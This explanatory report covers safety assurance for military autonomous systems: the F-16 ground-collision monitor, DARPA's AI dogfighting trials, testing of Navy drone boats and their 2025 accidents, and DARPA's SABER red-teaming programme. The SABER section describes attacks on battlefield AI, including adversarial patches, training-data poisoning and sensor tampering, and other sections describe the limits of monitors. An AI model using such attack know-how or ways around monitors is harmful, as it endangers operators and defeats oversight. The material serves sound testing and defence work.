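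AFRL developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16. According to AFRL, the system relies on GPS and a digital map of the terrain. The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began immediately. When that path comes too close to the terrain, the software starts the recovery. On the F-16, the recovery is always the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and pilots know it from their training.

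The designers ranked preventing crashes third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The requirements therefore rule out a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, at speeds too low for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem that supports Auto GCAS has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

To decide how late the system should act, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that pilots would not find a recovery a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

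AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The totals may differ because the organisations counted at different times. AFRL attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. Together, these figures suggest that it could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths, but the 98 percent is the developer's own estimate. The saves are stronger evidence that the system works, though they do not show how often it failed to act when it should have.

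Auto GCAS reached the F-35 in 2019, and Israel is buying it for its F-16s, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026). Taiwan is still waiting for a version that works with its older jets' analogue flight controls. A Taiwanese F-16V without the system crashed into the sea in January 2026. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a former instructor warned against blaming the crash on the system's absence, because Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer has failed.

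This record is good evidence for run-time assurance against one hazard, collision with the ground. But that hazard is easier to guard against than most, because the ground does not move and engineers can map it in advance.

### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), the untrusted pilot was a machine-learning agent, a program that learns which actions to take. ACE began with dogfights, in which aircraft fight at close range. In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between simulated F-16s. An agent from the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced Air Force pilot in all five rounds. The agent had its opponent's exact position, which a real pilot often lacks.

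ACE moved from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft in less than three years, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In early December 2022, developers loaded their agents into the X-62A VISTA at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and flew it several times over several days. An AFRL project on autonomous air combat also used the aircraft that year, and the two projects together flew it for more than 17 hours, according to The Debrief.

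The ACE team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. Engineers retrained the AI daily, updated the flight control software overnight and flew the new version the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, first in defensive and then in offensive manoeuvres. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them little more than a second apart if that was their closing speed.

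Two safety pilots stayed in the X-62A's cockpit, in effect serving as both monitor and backup. Human pilots can respond to hazards that no engineer thought to include in the software, but they need time to notice them, and they can pass out, as the student did in 2016. Their presence also let the team fly software that had changed overnight without first proving it safe.

The ACE dogfights support the conclusion that the team could safely test non-deterministic AI, software that may respond differently to the same situation, with pilots on board. Edwards Air Force Base made a broader claim, presenting the dogfights as proof that the military could safely use such software. Even if unchanged software flew 21 times without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 13 percent, at 95 percent confidence. ACE's software changed throughout the tests, so its flights provide less evidence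 than that about any one version.

*AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the AI-controlled F-16 in May 2024 as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. The ride showed that a senior official was willing to accept the risk, but it did not measure how far pilots trust the agent.

ACE tried to measure that trust. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted an L-29 training jet with sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses while they worked with automation. Such measurements can show that a pilot is tense or distracted, but not whether the software deserves the pilot's trust. According to Hobbs and colleagues, test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more when they knew it was 98 percent reliable and when they could turn it off. Auto GCAS performs a single manoeuvre that pilots can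 easily recognise and predict, whereas a dogfighting agent has to keep choosing new ones.

The flights also left out much of the difficulty of air combat. In earlier X-62A tests, the agents had "perfect" information and worked with simulations instead of live sensors, according to James Valpiani, who managed DARPA's follow-on programme until July 2026. He told Aerospace America that all previous DARPA and Air Force research on AI for air combat had used some form of simulation in place of what a human pilot would experience. An agent that wins when it knows its opponent's position may do much worse when it has to estimate that position from a noisy radar signal.

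### Live sensors and more aircraft

DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), aims to remove these simplifications. Its agents are meant to fight in groups and beyond visual range. According to DARPA's *AIR*, developers will first demonstrate the software on crewed F-16s and then transfer it to an uncrewed combat aircraft. DARPA has invested more than $132 million in the programme, Aerospace America reports. Military Aerospace's *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence* (September 2025) reports an $11.4 million award that extends the contractor STR's work through 2028.

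AIR uses several ordinary F-16s that engineers have adapted under VENOM, a joint project with the Air Force. According to DARPA (2026), the conversion kit lets an AI agent control the aircraft without changing its core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. On the first autonomous flight, which DARPA announced in July 2026, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land.

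The agents on these jets must use the same sensors, weapons models and communications as the rest of the F-16 fleet. Valpiani told Aerospace America that the agents would start with basic dogfighting, then fight single opponents at growing distances. After that they will fight two against two, and then four against four, which a new human pilot may need one to two years to master. They will also face electronic warfare, in which an opponent jams or deceives their sensors and radios.

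Each added aircraft creates more ways for an agent that flies well alone to fail in a group. Two agents that can each avoid a collision alone might both turn the same way when trying to avoid each other. Agents also have to divide up targets, and the radio link they would use for this may fail. Results from one-against-one fights cannot show how well agents will coordinate.

Other tests on the X-62A have already used a live sensor. Across eight flights, an agent used infrared sensor data to steer the X-62A towards a T-38 jet and completed 27 intercepts, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). These tests took place in April, before Valpiani said that all earlier work had involved some simulation, and they are at least a partial exception to his claim. Lockheed Martin, whose engineers built the agent, does not report how many attempts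 failed. An intercept is also simpler than a fight, because the agent only has to reach a position from which it could attack.

The Test Pilot School tested enhanced safety rules on the X-62A in the same month, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The rules are meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding operating limits set by the user. The school also installed an agent from an outside supplier. If the rules work for any agent, the school can let outside developers fly their software without verifying each version. But its announcement does not give the limits, how often the rules intervened or whether they ever failed.

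DARPA acknowledged in July that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and whether it deserves trust in the confusion of war. The announcement included no measurements of pilots' trust.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

A monitor protects only against the hazards its designers included. The rules for Auto GCAS address only collisions with the ground, so engineers developed a separate system to prevent collisions with other aircraft. Air Combat Command describes that system and the plans to combine it with Auto GCAS.

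Auto GCAS can save a pilot who has passed out, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target, without identifying which of these happened. It could also save an aircraft flown by a neural network whose mistake nobody can explain. Designers of such safeguards have to list the outcomes they want to prevent, such as hitting the ground or leaving the test range, but these are far fewer than the ways a learned pilot can go wrong.

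Run-time limits work for outcomes that engineers can define by position and speed, but engineers cannot define some of the worst outcomes in combat this way. A fighter attacking a friendly aircraft may be flying safely by every measure the monitor checks. A rule against such attacks requires software that can identify aircraft, which will probably be another learned component.

Suppose that without a monitor, a learned pilot would hit the ground on one flight in 1,000 and attack the wrong aircraft on another one in 1,000. A monitor that prevents 98 percent of ground collisions would reduce their rate to one in 50,000 flights but leave the rate of attacks on the wrong aircraft unchanged. The total rate of serious accidents would fall by only about half.

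Adding more rules helps, but the rules can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. If separate monitors handle the two hazards, the aircraft may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary while doing so. A combined monitor can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Each added monitor also adds parts that can fail or that an attacker can target.

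The monitor must also be verified, and Hobbs and colleagues favour breaking this task into smaller proofs, using assume-guarantee contracts like those for the taxiing aircraft. Such a proof can show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are complete. Hobbs and colleagues quote an earlier judgement that writing specifications is "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems.

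On the F-16s in AIR, a safety pilot on board can still take over when something happens that no rule covers. DARPA plans to pass the finished agents to the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. A person supervising several of these jets from another cockpit will have less information about each one than a safety pilot on board would, and will need a radio link to intervene.

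## Testing ground robots and unmanned boats: Army and Navy laboratory work

The Army and the Navy already test vehicles with nobody on board to take over. If something goes wrong, a ground robot can stop and a boat can cut its engine. This fallback looks simpler than a jet's, but a stopped vehicle can still endanger others, as happened in the Navy's 2025 drone-boat trials.

### Choosing methods for each stage of a vehicle's life

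*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) sorts assurance methods by the stage at which engineers would use them. Maggie Wigness works at the Army Research Laboratory, and Ellis and Fiondella were at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth. The three wrote it partly for the officials who buy military equipment and plan its testing.

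| Phase | Purpose | Examples of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Make the vehicle safer while engineers design and assemble it | Learning from human feedback, estimating uncertainty, generating a controller from a formal specification |
| Acquisition | Measure how well the finished vehicle or component works | Safety standards, software testing, automatic searches for failures |
| Sustainment | Monitor and adapt the vehicle in service | Run-time monitors, recovery from faults |

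An off-road robot might learn to drive by copying a soldier who steers it along grassy tracks. If it then reaches a marsh, which the soldier never crossed, it cannot reliably judge whether the ground is safe. During development, engineers can make the robot estimate this uncertainty and favor familiar ground. The same three researchers and two colleagues had published a risk-averse method of this kind in 2021. In service, dust may cover the robot's camera. If the robot detects that it is performing poorly, it can stop navigating by camera and estimate its position from its own movement instead.

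Assurance methods, like attacks on a model, can be white-box or black-box, and a white-box method needs the source code or a model of the system. Ellis and colleagues consider white-box methods better for components and black-box methods often better for whole systems. A proof about the robot's planner may be practical, while a proof about the whole robot would have to cover too many situations. A buyer may also never see the source code if the parts come from several companies. But a black-box test can reveal a failure without revealing its cause. If the robot hits a rock, the detector may have missed the rock, or the planner may have ignored it.

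The two levels also need different measurements. The researchers suggest judging a whole vehicle by the outcome of a set mission, and a learned component by measures such as its robustness to new surroundings. How serious a component's errors are depends on the vehicle. In a car, a false alarm that causes an unnecessary stop is usually less serious than a missed pedestrian, but an accuracy score may count them equally.

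Ellis and colleagues write that no framework exists for comparing how thorough and effective these methods are. Suppose a company offers a proof about its robot's planner, a test of the detector on 10,000 pictures and a report on 50 field trials. The buyer has no agreed way to decide which evidence is strongest, or whether all three overlook the same danger. Researchers have tried to measure how thoroughly tests examine a neural network by counting how many of its units the tests activate, but later studies found this insufficient.

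Ellis and colleagues conclude from the number of works they cite that most research concerns development, and that acquisition and sustainment need more study. But they cite 26 works on development, 24 on acquisition and 10 on sustainment, so the only clear shortage is in sustainment methods, for vehicles already in service.

### Searching for the cases where a vehicle fails

Nobody can test every picture a vehicle's camera might take, so Ellis and colleagues recommend software that searches for the most revealing tests. One example is the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which researchers have also tried on an autonomous surface vessel. Testers give it a set of possible missions and a way to score the vehicle's performance, and the tool searches for conditions near the boundary between success and failure.

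Testing a boat under every combination of six conditions, such as its speed and the height of the waves, with ten values of each, would take a million scenarios, or almost two years of simulation at one a minute. A search can save most of this time. If the boat avoids another vessel travelling at 5 knots but hits one travelling at 15, the next test should be at 10 knots. Each test halves the remaining gap, so seven tests locate the boundary to within a tenth of a knot. This simple search would miss a second range of speeds at which the boat fails.

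The search depends on how the boat's performance is scored. Scoring only whether it collides with another vessel is too crude, because the boat can avoid a collision by luck or by forcing the other vessel to swerve.

### Scoring a boat on rules that require judgement

Vessels on the high seas must follow the 1972 international collision regulations, known as COLREGs. When two vessels meet, the rules generally make one the give-way vessel, which has to keep clear, and the other the stand-on vessel, which should hold its course and speed. The rules also require a safe speed and passing distance, but *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that the 41 rules lack specific quantities for measuring compliance, because their drafters had human sailors in mind.

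The Navy has supported work on collision avoidance for unmanned boats for at least twenty years. Benjamin, Leonard and colleagues (2006) described a method for real unmanned craft in *A Method for Protocol-Based Collision Avoidance between Autonomous Marine Surface Craft*. Michael Benjamin was working at a Navy centre in Newport, Rhode Island, at the time. The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the Navy, later supported the scoring system in *Quantifying protocol evaluation for autonomous collision avoidance* (Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018).

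Woerner and colleagues found that developers often claimed to comply with the rules without defining compliance. One program correctly never turned left in a head-on encounter, but it did not favour turns large enough for the other crew to notice. The rules require a change of course to be "readily apparent" but do not give an angle. Courts have set the minimum at 35 degrees, while sailors often expect at least 30. A crew that turns too little can share the blame for a collision.

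The scoring software examines the tracks of both vessels and gives a mark from 0 to 100 percent for each rule that applied. It scores safety separately, using the distance between the vessels and their angles to each other at the closest point of approach. If **r** is the other vessel's position relative to the boat and **w** is its relative velocity, they are closest at time:

t = −(**r** · **w**)/|**w**|²

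The distance between them is then |**r** + **w**t|. Suppose the boat is heading north at 20 knots. Another vessel, two nautical miles ahead and two to the right, is heading west at the same speed. If neither changes course, they collide in six minutes. The boat is the give-way vessel because the other is on its right. For instant turns at constant speed, the results are:

| Turn by the boat | Closest distance in nautical miles | Where the boat passes |
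|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Collision |
| 10 degrees right | 0.25 | Behind the other vessel |
| 20 degrees right | 0.49 | Behind |
| 35 degrees right | 0.85 | Behind |
| 35 degrees left | 0.85 | In front |
| 35 degrees right, three minutes late | 0.43 | Behind |

Left and right turns of 35 degrees leave the same distance between the vessels, but the left turn takes the boat across the other vessel's bow, which the rules require it to avoid if it can. The late turn is as large as the prompt one but leaves half the distance. Testers therefore have to consider distance, direction and timing together.

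Woerner and colleagues let the evaluator or certifying authority set the pass marks. The 20-degree turn narrowly fails if the limit is 0.5 nautical miles and passes if it is 0.4. Choosing the limit still takes judgement, but anyone can then examine the choice and apply the same limit to every boat.

The researchers propose using the scores as the basis of a "road test" for autonomous boats before they sail among crewed vessels. They divide compliance into eleven categories, including fog, lights and sound signals, but concentrate on encounters between vessels in sight of each other. A boat could therefore pass the manoeuvring test and still misread another vessel's lights at night.

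Simulating the other vessels is also difficult. If they follow fixed tracks, a test can't show what happens when two crews, or two computers, respond to each other. Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, working outside the Navy, developed simulated vessels that follow the rules and react to traffic, and tested 4,049 critical scenarios (*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, 2025). They wrote that no standard existed for simulations of this kind.

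### What counts as reasonable behaviour

In April 2014 the Naval Research Laboratory hosted the first meeting of the Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group. It was originally meant to find out whether mathematics could reduce the huge number of situations that engineers have to check. The participants left with a list of unsolved problems and concluded that they needed experts from more disciplines. Signe Redfield of the laboratory also chaired a group writing a guide to verification for the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, according to *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems* (Redfield, 2019).

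Redfield also worked with eight other researchers to set out the remaining problems in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024). People expect a human to act reasonably when something unforeseen happens, but engineers find it very hard to turn "reasonable" into a requirement that a machine can meet and a tester can check. The collision rules are unusual because decades of court decisions help show what counts as reasonable.

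Even a precise requirement can be impossible to test directly. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about three million hours without an accident, or 342 years of continuous driving by one car. A large fleet could finish sooner, but testers would have to put many unverified cars on the road.

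Engineers usually work out how reliable each sensor, actuator and controller must be for the whole system to meet its target. Leahy and colleagues consider this harder for autonomous systems. For example, the requirement "stop ten feet from a pedestrian" involves what the sensors detect, what the software decides and how the brakes respond. Engineers describe each of these in different terms, so the results are hard to combine into a claim about the whole car.

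A system with a monitor still needs a way to choose its response. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but it cannot by itself determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or keep to safer roads. The Air Force's ground-collision system doesn't have to make this choice because it always performs the same recovery.

### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

In 2025 the Navy was testing speedboats that could travel in groups without a person steering each one. One model, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), is a 16-foot boat from BlackSea Technologies of Maryland. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea. Some boats in the trials ran autonomy software from other companies, so those trials tested the boat, the software, and the connection between them.

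In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that used Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs, automatically idled and drifted near other vessels, and crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in the Law in Action blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, reported the incident and had seen a follow-up report in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril defends its failed tests in general as trial and error, according to Semafor.

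On 23 June a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of a Californian harbour when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, and rescuers pulled the captain from the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR) as saying that a preliminary investigation had found an "inadvertent command" to start the engine. NAVWAR halted the exercise for a safety review. It did not say whether the instruction came from a person or a technical fault, or confirm that the vessel was a GARC. Four unnamed people told Reuters that BlackSea had made the vessel.

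In July a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and two sources verified them. One boat came from BlackSea and the other from its competitor Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) said it appeared to be the first high-profile accident of its kind.

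The videos are good evidence of the July collision, and the Navy's statement is good evidence that an unwanted command started the engine in June. The causes are much less certain. One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had combined to cause both accidents, and that communication had failed between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. That would make them integration failures, but Reuters did not report a second source, and the Navy and both boat makers declined to comment.

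Two unnamed people also said that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The pause does not show that L3Harris caused either accident. Reuters did not say whose software was controlling the boats, and L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

Two products that work separately can fail when combined. Suppose a boat's controls cut the engine, as a sensible precaution, if they receive no command for one second. The autonomy software sends a command every half second in its own tests, but only every 1.2 seconds when it coordinates 30 boats. Both products pass their suppliers' tests, but the boats stop in the water. An assume-guarantee contract would reveal the mismatch before launch, because the controls assume a command at least once a second and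 the software does not guarantee it.

The towing accident calls for another kind of rule, one that makes the boat's controls block all engine commands while it is under tow. With that rule in place, the source of the unwanted command might not have mattered. But engineers would have had to treat towing as part of the system's operation, even though a boat under tow isn't navigating.

Responsibility for shared technology was also unclear. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, finished a classified report on the Navy's unmanned systems in March 2025, before these accidents. It released a public version in June 2026, as Ceder (2026) reported in *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*. According to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*, the auditors found that technologies that all kinds of unmanned vehicle need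 had no dedicated office and too few resources. In late 2025 the Navy moved about 200 projects from 25 offices into one organisation.

Another way to reduce the problem is to make one supplier responsible for both the boat and its software. HII does this with its Romulus-25, according to MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test*. Two of the boats completed sea trials that included government-led autonomy assessments and tests in degraded conditions. But the company's announcement gives no failure rates, and a single supplier still has to make its own parts work together.

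### From trials to patrols

The Navy has kept using the GARC. In March 2026 a Pentagon spokesman said the boats had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles on patrol during operations against Iran (Jeans, 2026, *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*). An unnamed source told Jeans that one GARC had recently become inoperable in a failed test in the Middle East.

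The patrol figures show how much the boats were used, not how reliable they are. Even if the boats had no serious failure in 450 hours, the true failure rate could be as high as one every 150 hours, at 95 percent confidence. The boats averaged only about 5 knots, so the patrols are also weak evidence of how they behave at high speed. In July 2026 the Navy confirmed the GARC's first live-fire training exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). A medium-sized unmanned vessel was making its first deployment by late October, according to *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026).

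DARPA can borrow a military vehicle for a programme, as it did for the ACE dogfights, but the services own the vehicles, run the test ranges and employ the people who will operate the finished systems. Their engineers can therefore test parts of an operation that simulations and short demonstrations easily leave out. In June 2025 engineers at NIWC Atlantic, a Navy engineering centre, launched an unmanned vessel called Lightfish from South Carolina to cross the Atlantic. They wanted to show that the Navy could keep command of the vessel as it passed from one military area of responsibility to another. Keeping command depends on people and procedures as well as the vessel.

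Such trials are expensive, and outsiders learn little from them if the Navy keeps the results private. Without the full findings on the June and July accidents, a company that builds autonomy software for another boat cannot check whether its product has the same fault. By contrast, any laboratory can download Armory and repeat an attack on a detector.

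## Attacking complete military systems to test them: the SABER programme

No public account of the Navy's drone-boat accidents blames an enemy, but an enemy would look for faults like those and try to trigger them. In March 2025 DARPA published a call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, for a programme in which a red team would attack AI-dependent ground vehicles and drones in near-combat conditions.

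### Why laboratory attacks may not work in the field

DARPA argued that most researchers who had defeated AI models had advantages an enemy might lack. They often knew the model's parameters, and they could alter its input directly, one image at a time. A model on a military vehicle gets its images from a moving sensor in all kinds of weather. A printed patch that fools a detector indoors would also have to work in the field, despite glare and changing distances and angles, and someone would have to attach it to a real object, such as a truck. DARPA therefore called the published results an upper bound on how well such attacks work, and wanted to know how close an attacker could come to that bound in practice.

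That bound applies only to the attacks the researchers tried. A test of the finished detector leaves out attacks that tamper with the convoy drone's training pictures or its video feed, so the drone could be easier to defeat than the laboratory results suggest. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's programme manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that security work on AI had been "overly focused on the model", when an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data and the links between them.

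In slides for bidders, also titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) wrote that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist". The Pentagon has an established process for testing its own computer networks by attacking them, but for AI, according to Bastian, it had no test ground, no adequate tools and no rules for certifying a red team. He was arguing for his own programme, but others had noticed the same gap. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had recommended red-team exercises for AI and said that systematic testing of real-world systems had "only just begun". Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, still found that red teams for generative AI mostly looked for flaws in individual models and neglected how models, users and surroundings affect one another.

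### Who attacks what

SABER's red team consists of contractors and a government team. Most of the contractors develop attack methods, and one combines these into a toolkit. Bastian hopes the toolkit will eventually include a software agent that recommends which attacks to try. The government team, which may include national laboratories and military operators, carries out the attacks. The defenders, called blue teams, supply vehicles they have already developed, along with their software and data.

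| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Off-road ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Cameras, perhaps thermal imaging |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed when driving itself | Share of missions completed |
| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |
| Months of the programme | 5–13 | 14–22 |

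The ground vehicle probably comes from RACER, a DARPA programme on off-road driving. A bidder assumed so in a question published in DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), and DARPA did not correct the assumption in its answer. DARPA says RACER has since held its eighth and last experiment, in the Californian desert.

Each exercise consists of four experiments, each lasting about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team receives general information about the vehicle, but no passwords and no advance copy of the model. DARPA also plans to vary the team's access, from full knowledge of the model to what it calls "hidden-box" access. This comparison could be one of the programme's most useful results, because it would show whether attacks still work without full knowledge of the model, and therefore how much secrecy protects it.

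The programme's hypothesis is that a red team can assess a system more effectively with the new tools than without them. The government team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which serves as the baseline for later ones. But the team works on the same type of vehicle each time and learns from its earlier attempts, so part of any improvement may come from practice. A second team that kept the old tools for all nine months would show how much improvement comes from practice alone.

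### What counts as an attack

SABER covers models that classify or detect things, such as the convoy drone's detector, but not language models. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that companies were already red-teaming language models but were not looking at the older kinds of machine learning inside battlefield equipment. Excluding language models suits the programme's target, which DARPA's *SABER* web page describes as vehicles the military could deploy within one to three years. It also means SABER's findings may not apply to a vehicle that uses a language model to plan its actions.

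DARPA has said that the red team may attack the system around the model, including software components, communication paths and the computer that runs the model, as long as the attack works through the AI. For example, the red team may corrupt a sensor's data so that a vehicle steers the wrong way, but it may not take control of the steering directly.

For the convoy drone, tampering with the detector's training pictures or its video feed would count as an attack on its AI. Taking over the planner would not, because the planner follows written rules and acts on the detector's output, and neither would a cyber attack on the operator's command post. The Pentagon already tests for conventional cyber attacks, so the drone's assurance case would need results from both kinds of test.

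DARPA would even accept an attack in which the model produces an unusual but accurate output, if that output exposes a weakness in the software that receives it and the mission suffers. Testing the model alone could not reveal this kind of failure, because the model's output is correct.

The red team is also supposed to degrade the decisions of the person supervising the vehicle. DARPA told bidders to assume that the vehicles would operate independently, but left open the possibility of experimenting with swarms. The programme does not cover making the vehicles harder to attack, but the red team will share what it learns with the blue teams.

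### How DARPA scores the red team

DARPA calls its measure AI red team effectiveness:

ARTE = 1/(θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The three weights, θ, add up to 1. An attack scores higher if it does more damage, takes less time or costs less. DARPA wants the score to rise 10 percent above the baseline by the third month of each exercise, 20 percent by the sixth and 40 percent by the ninth.

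Suppose the first attack leaves the ground vehicle with 80 percent of its normal speed, T and C are both 0.6, and the weights are equal. The score is 1.5, so the nine-month target is 2.1. The red team could reach it by cutting the vehicle's speed to 23 percent of normal with T and C unchanged, or by reducing T and C to 0.31 each without slowing the vehicle any further. A cheaper, faster attack is better for an attacker, but the same 40 percent gain in score could reflect very different dangers.

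With equal weights, the formula also rewards doing nothing. An attack that takes no time, costs nothing and has no effect gives P = 1, T = 0 and C = 0, and scores 3. With weights of 80 percent for performance and 10 percent each for time and cost, the original attack scores 1.32 and doing nothing scores 1.25. The evaluators therefore need to weight performance heavily or refuse to score attacks that have no effect. The call does not give the weights, and DARPA may change them between exercises, so a score for the drone may not be comparable with one for the ground vehicle.

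Bastian describes 1/ARTE as a stand-in for operational security risk. A low value means that attacks need few resources and are damaging, so the risk is high. But the value also depends on the red team's skill, so the measured risk rises if a better team attacks the same unchanged vehicle.

Average speed is also an incomplete measure of harm. An attack that makes the ground vehicle detect nonexistent obstacles will slow it down, but one that hides a real rock may leave it driving at full speed until it crashes. If that crash happens on one run in twenty, average speed may hardly change, even though hiding the rock is the more dangerous attack.

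### Contracts awarded, but no public results

DARPA extended the deadline for SABER proposals from 6 May to 3 June, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems* (2025). It expected to start the programme in early November 2025. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract on 1 February 2026, according to a copy of the award notice on SAM Daily (2026). Lockheed Martin received a $4.7 million contract the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

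In May, Kitware (2026), which also builds the testing software for AIQ, announced a two-year SABER contract worth $4 million. It is working with Scientific Systems Company on attacks that use physical objects, and will take part in the field tests. None of these announcements names the contractor responsible for the combined toolkit.

If the 24 months began with the February contracts, the ground exercise was due to run from June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. On that schedule, two of the eight experiments should have taken place by early October 2026, but as of that date there is no public report of any exercise or result.

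### What a red team can establish

The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as a structured search for flaws, "often in a controlled environment" and with the developers' help. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the definition. SABER moves the search into the field and gives the attackers less help, which makes a successful attack more convincing. If the red team repeatedly stops a vehicle by tampering with what its sensors detect, the vehicle has a weakness, even if its average score on other tests is high.

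A fall in average performance is harder to attribute to an attack, because vehicles also fail when nobody attacks them. Suppose the drone completes 18 of 20 missions normally and 14 of 20 under attack. If the attack had no effect, chance would still produce a drop at least that large about 12 percent of the time. A week-long experiment may not allow enough flights to tell whether the attack had an effect, especially if the team divides them among several attacks and levels of access.

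Failing to find a weakness is much weaker evidence. The 300 failure-free flights that would support a claim about the convoy drone's reliability have to represent its ordinary use, but an attacker looks for the one situation those flights missed. How much an unsuccessful search should reassure anyone depends on how likely the team was to succeed. If the evaluators begin by thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the drone has a serious weakness, an unsuccessful search changes that as follows:

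| Chance that the team would find an existing weakness | Chance that the drone still has one after the team finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 95% | 5% |

Nobody knows the figure in the first column for a real red team. Evaluators could estimate it by planting known weaknesses, like those in GARD's "test dummies", and counting how many the team finds. The estimate would be too high if the planted weaknesses were easier to find than the real ones.

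Another way to estimate how many weaknesses remain is to have two teams search separately. If one finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the likely total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. This estimate is too low because both teams will tend to find the easy ones, but it is better than having none. SABER, as planned, can't use this method because all its contractors join one red team and share everything they develop.

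An enemy may also have more time than the red team, and could study a captured drone for months. The developers also keep changing the vehicle. If they retrain the detector to resist a successful attack, the red team has to test it again to check the repair and look for weaknesses the retraining introduced.

These limits matter because red-teaming can reassure people without good reason. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that companies often advertise new AI products as red-teamed, although people still disagree about what the term covers. Knowing that a red team has attacked a drone is of little use to a commander who does not know how much time and what access the team had, or which attacks it tried.

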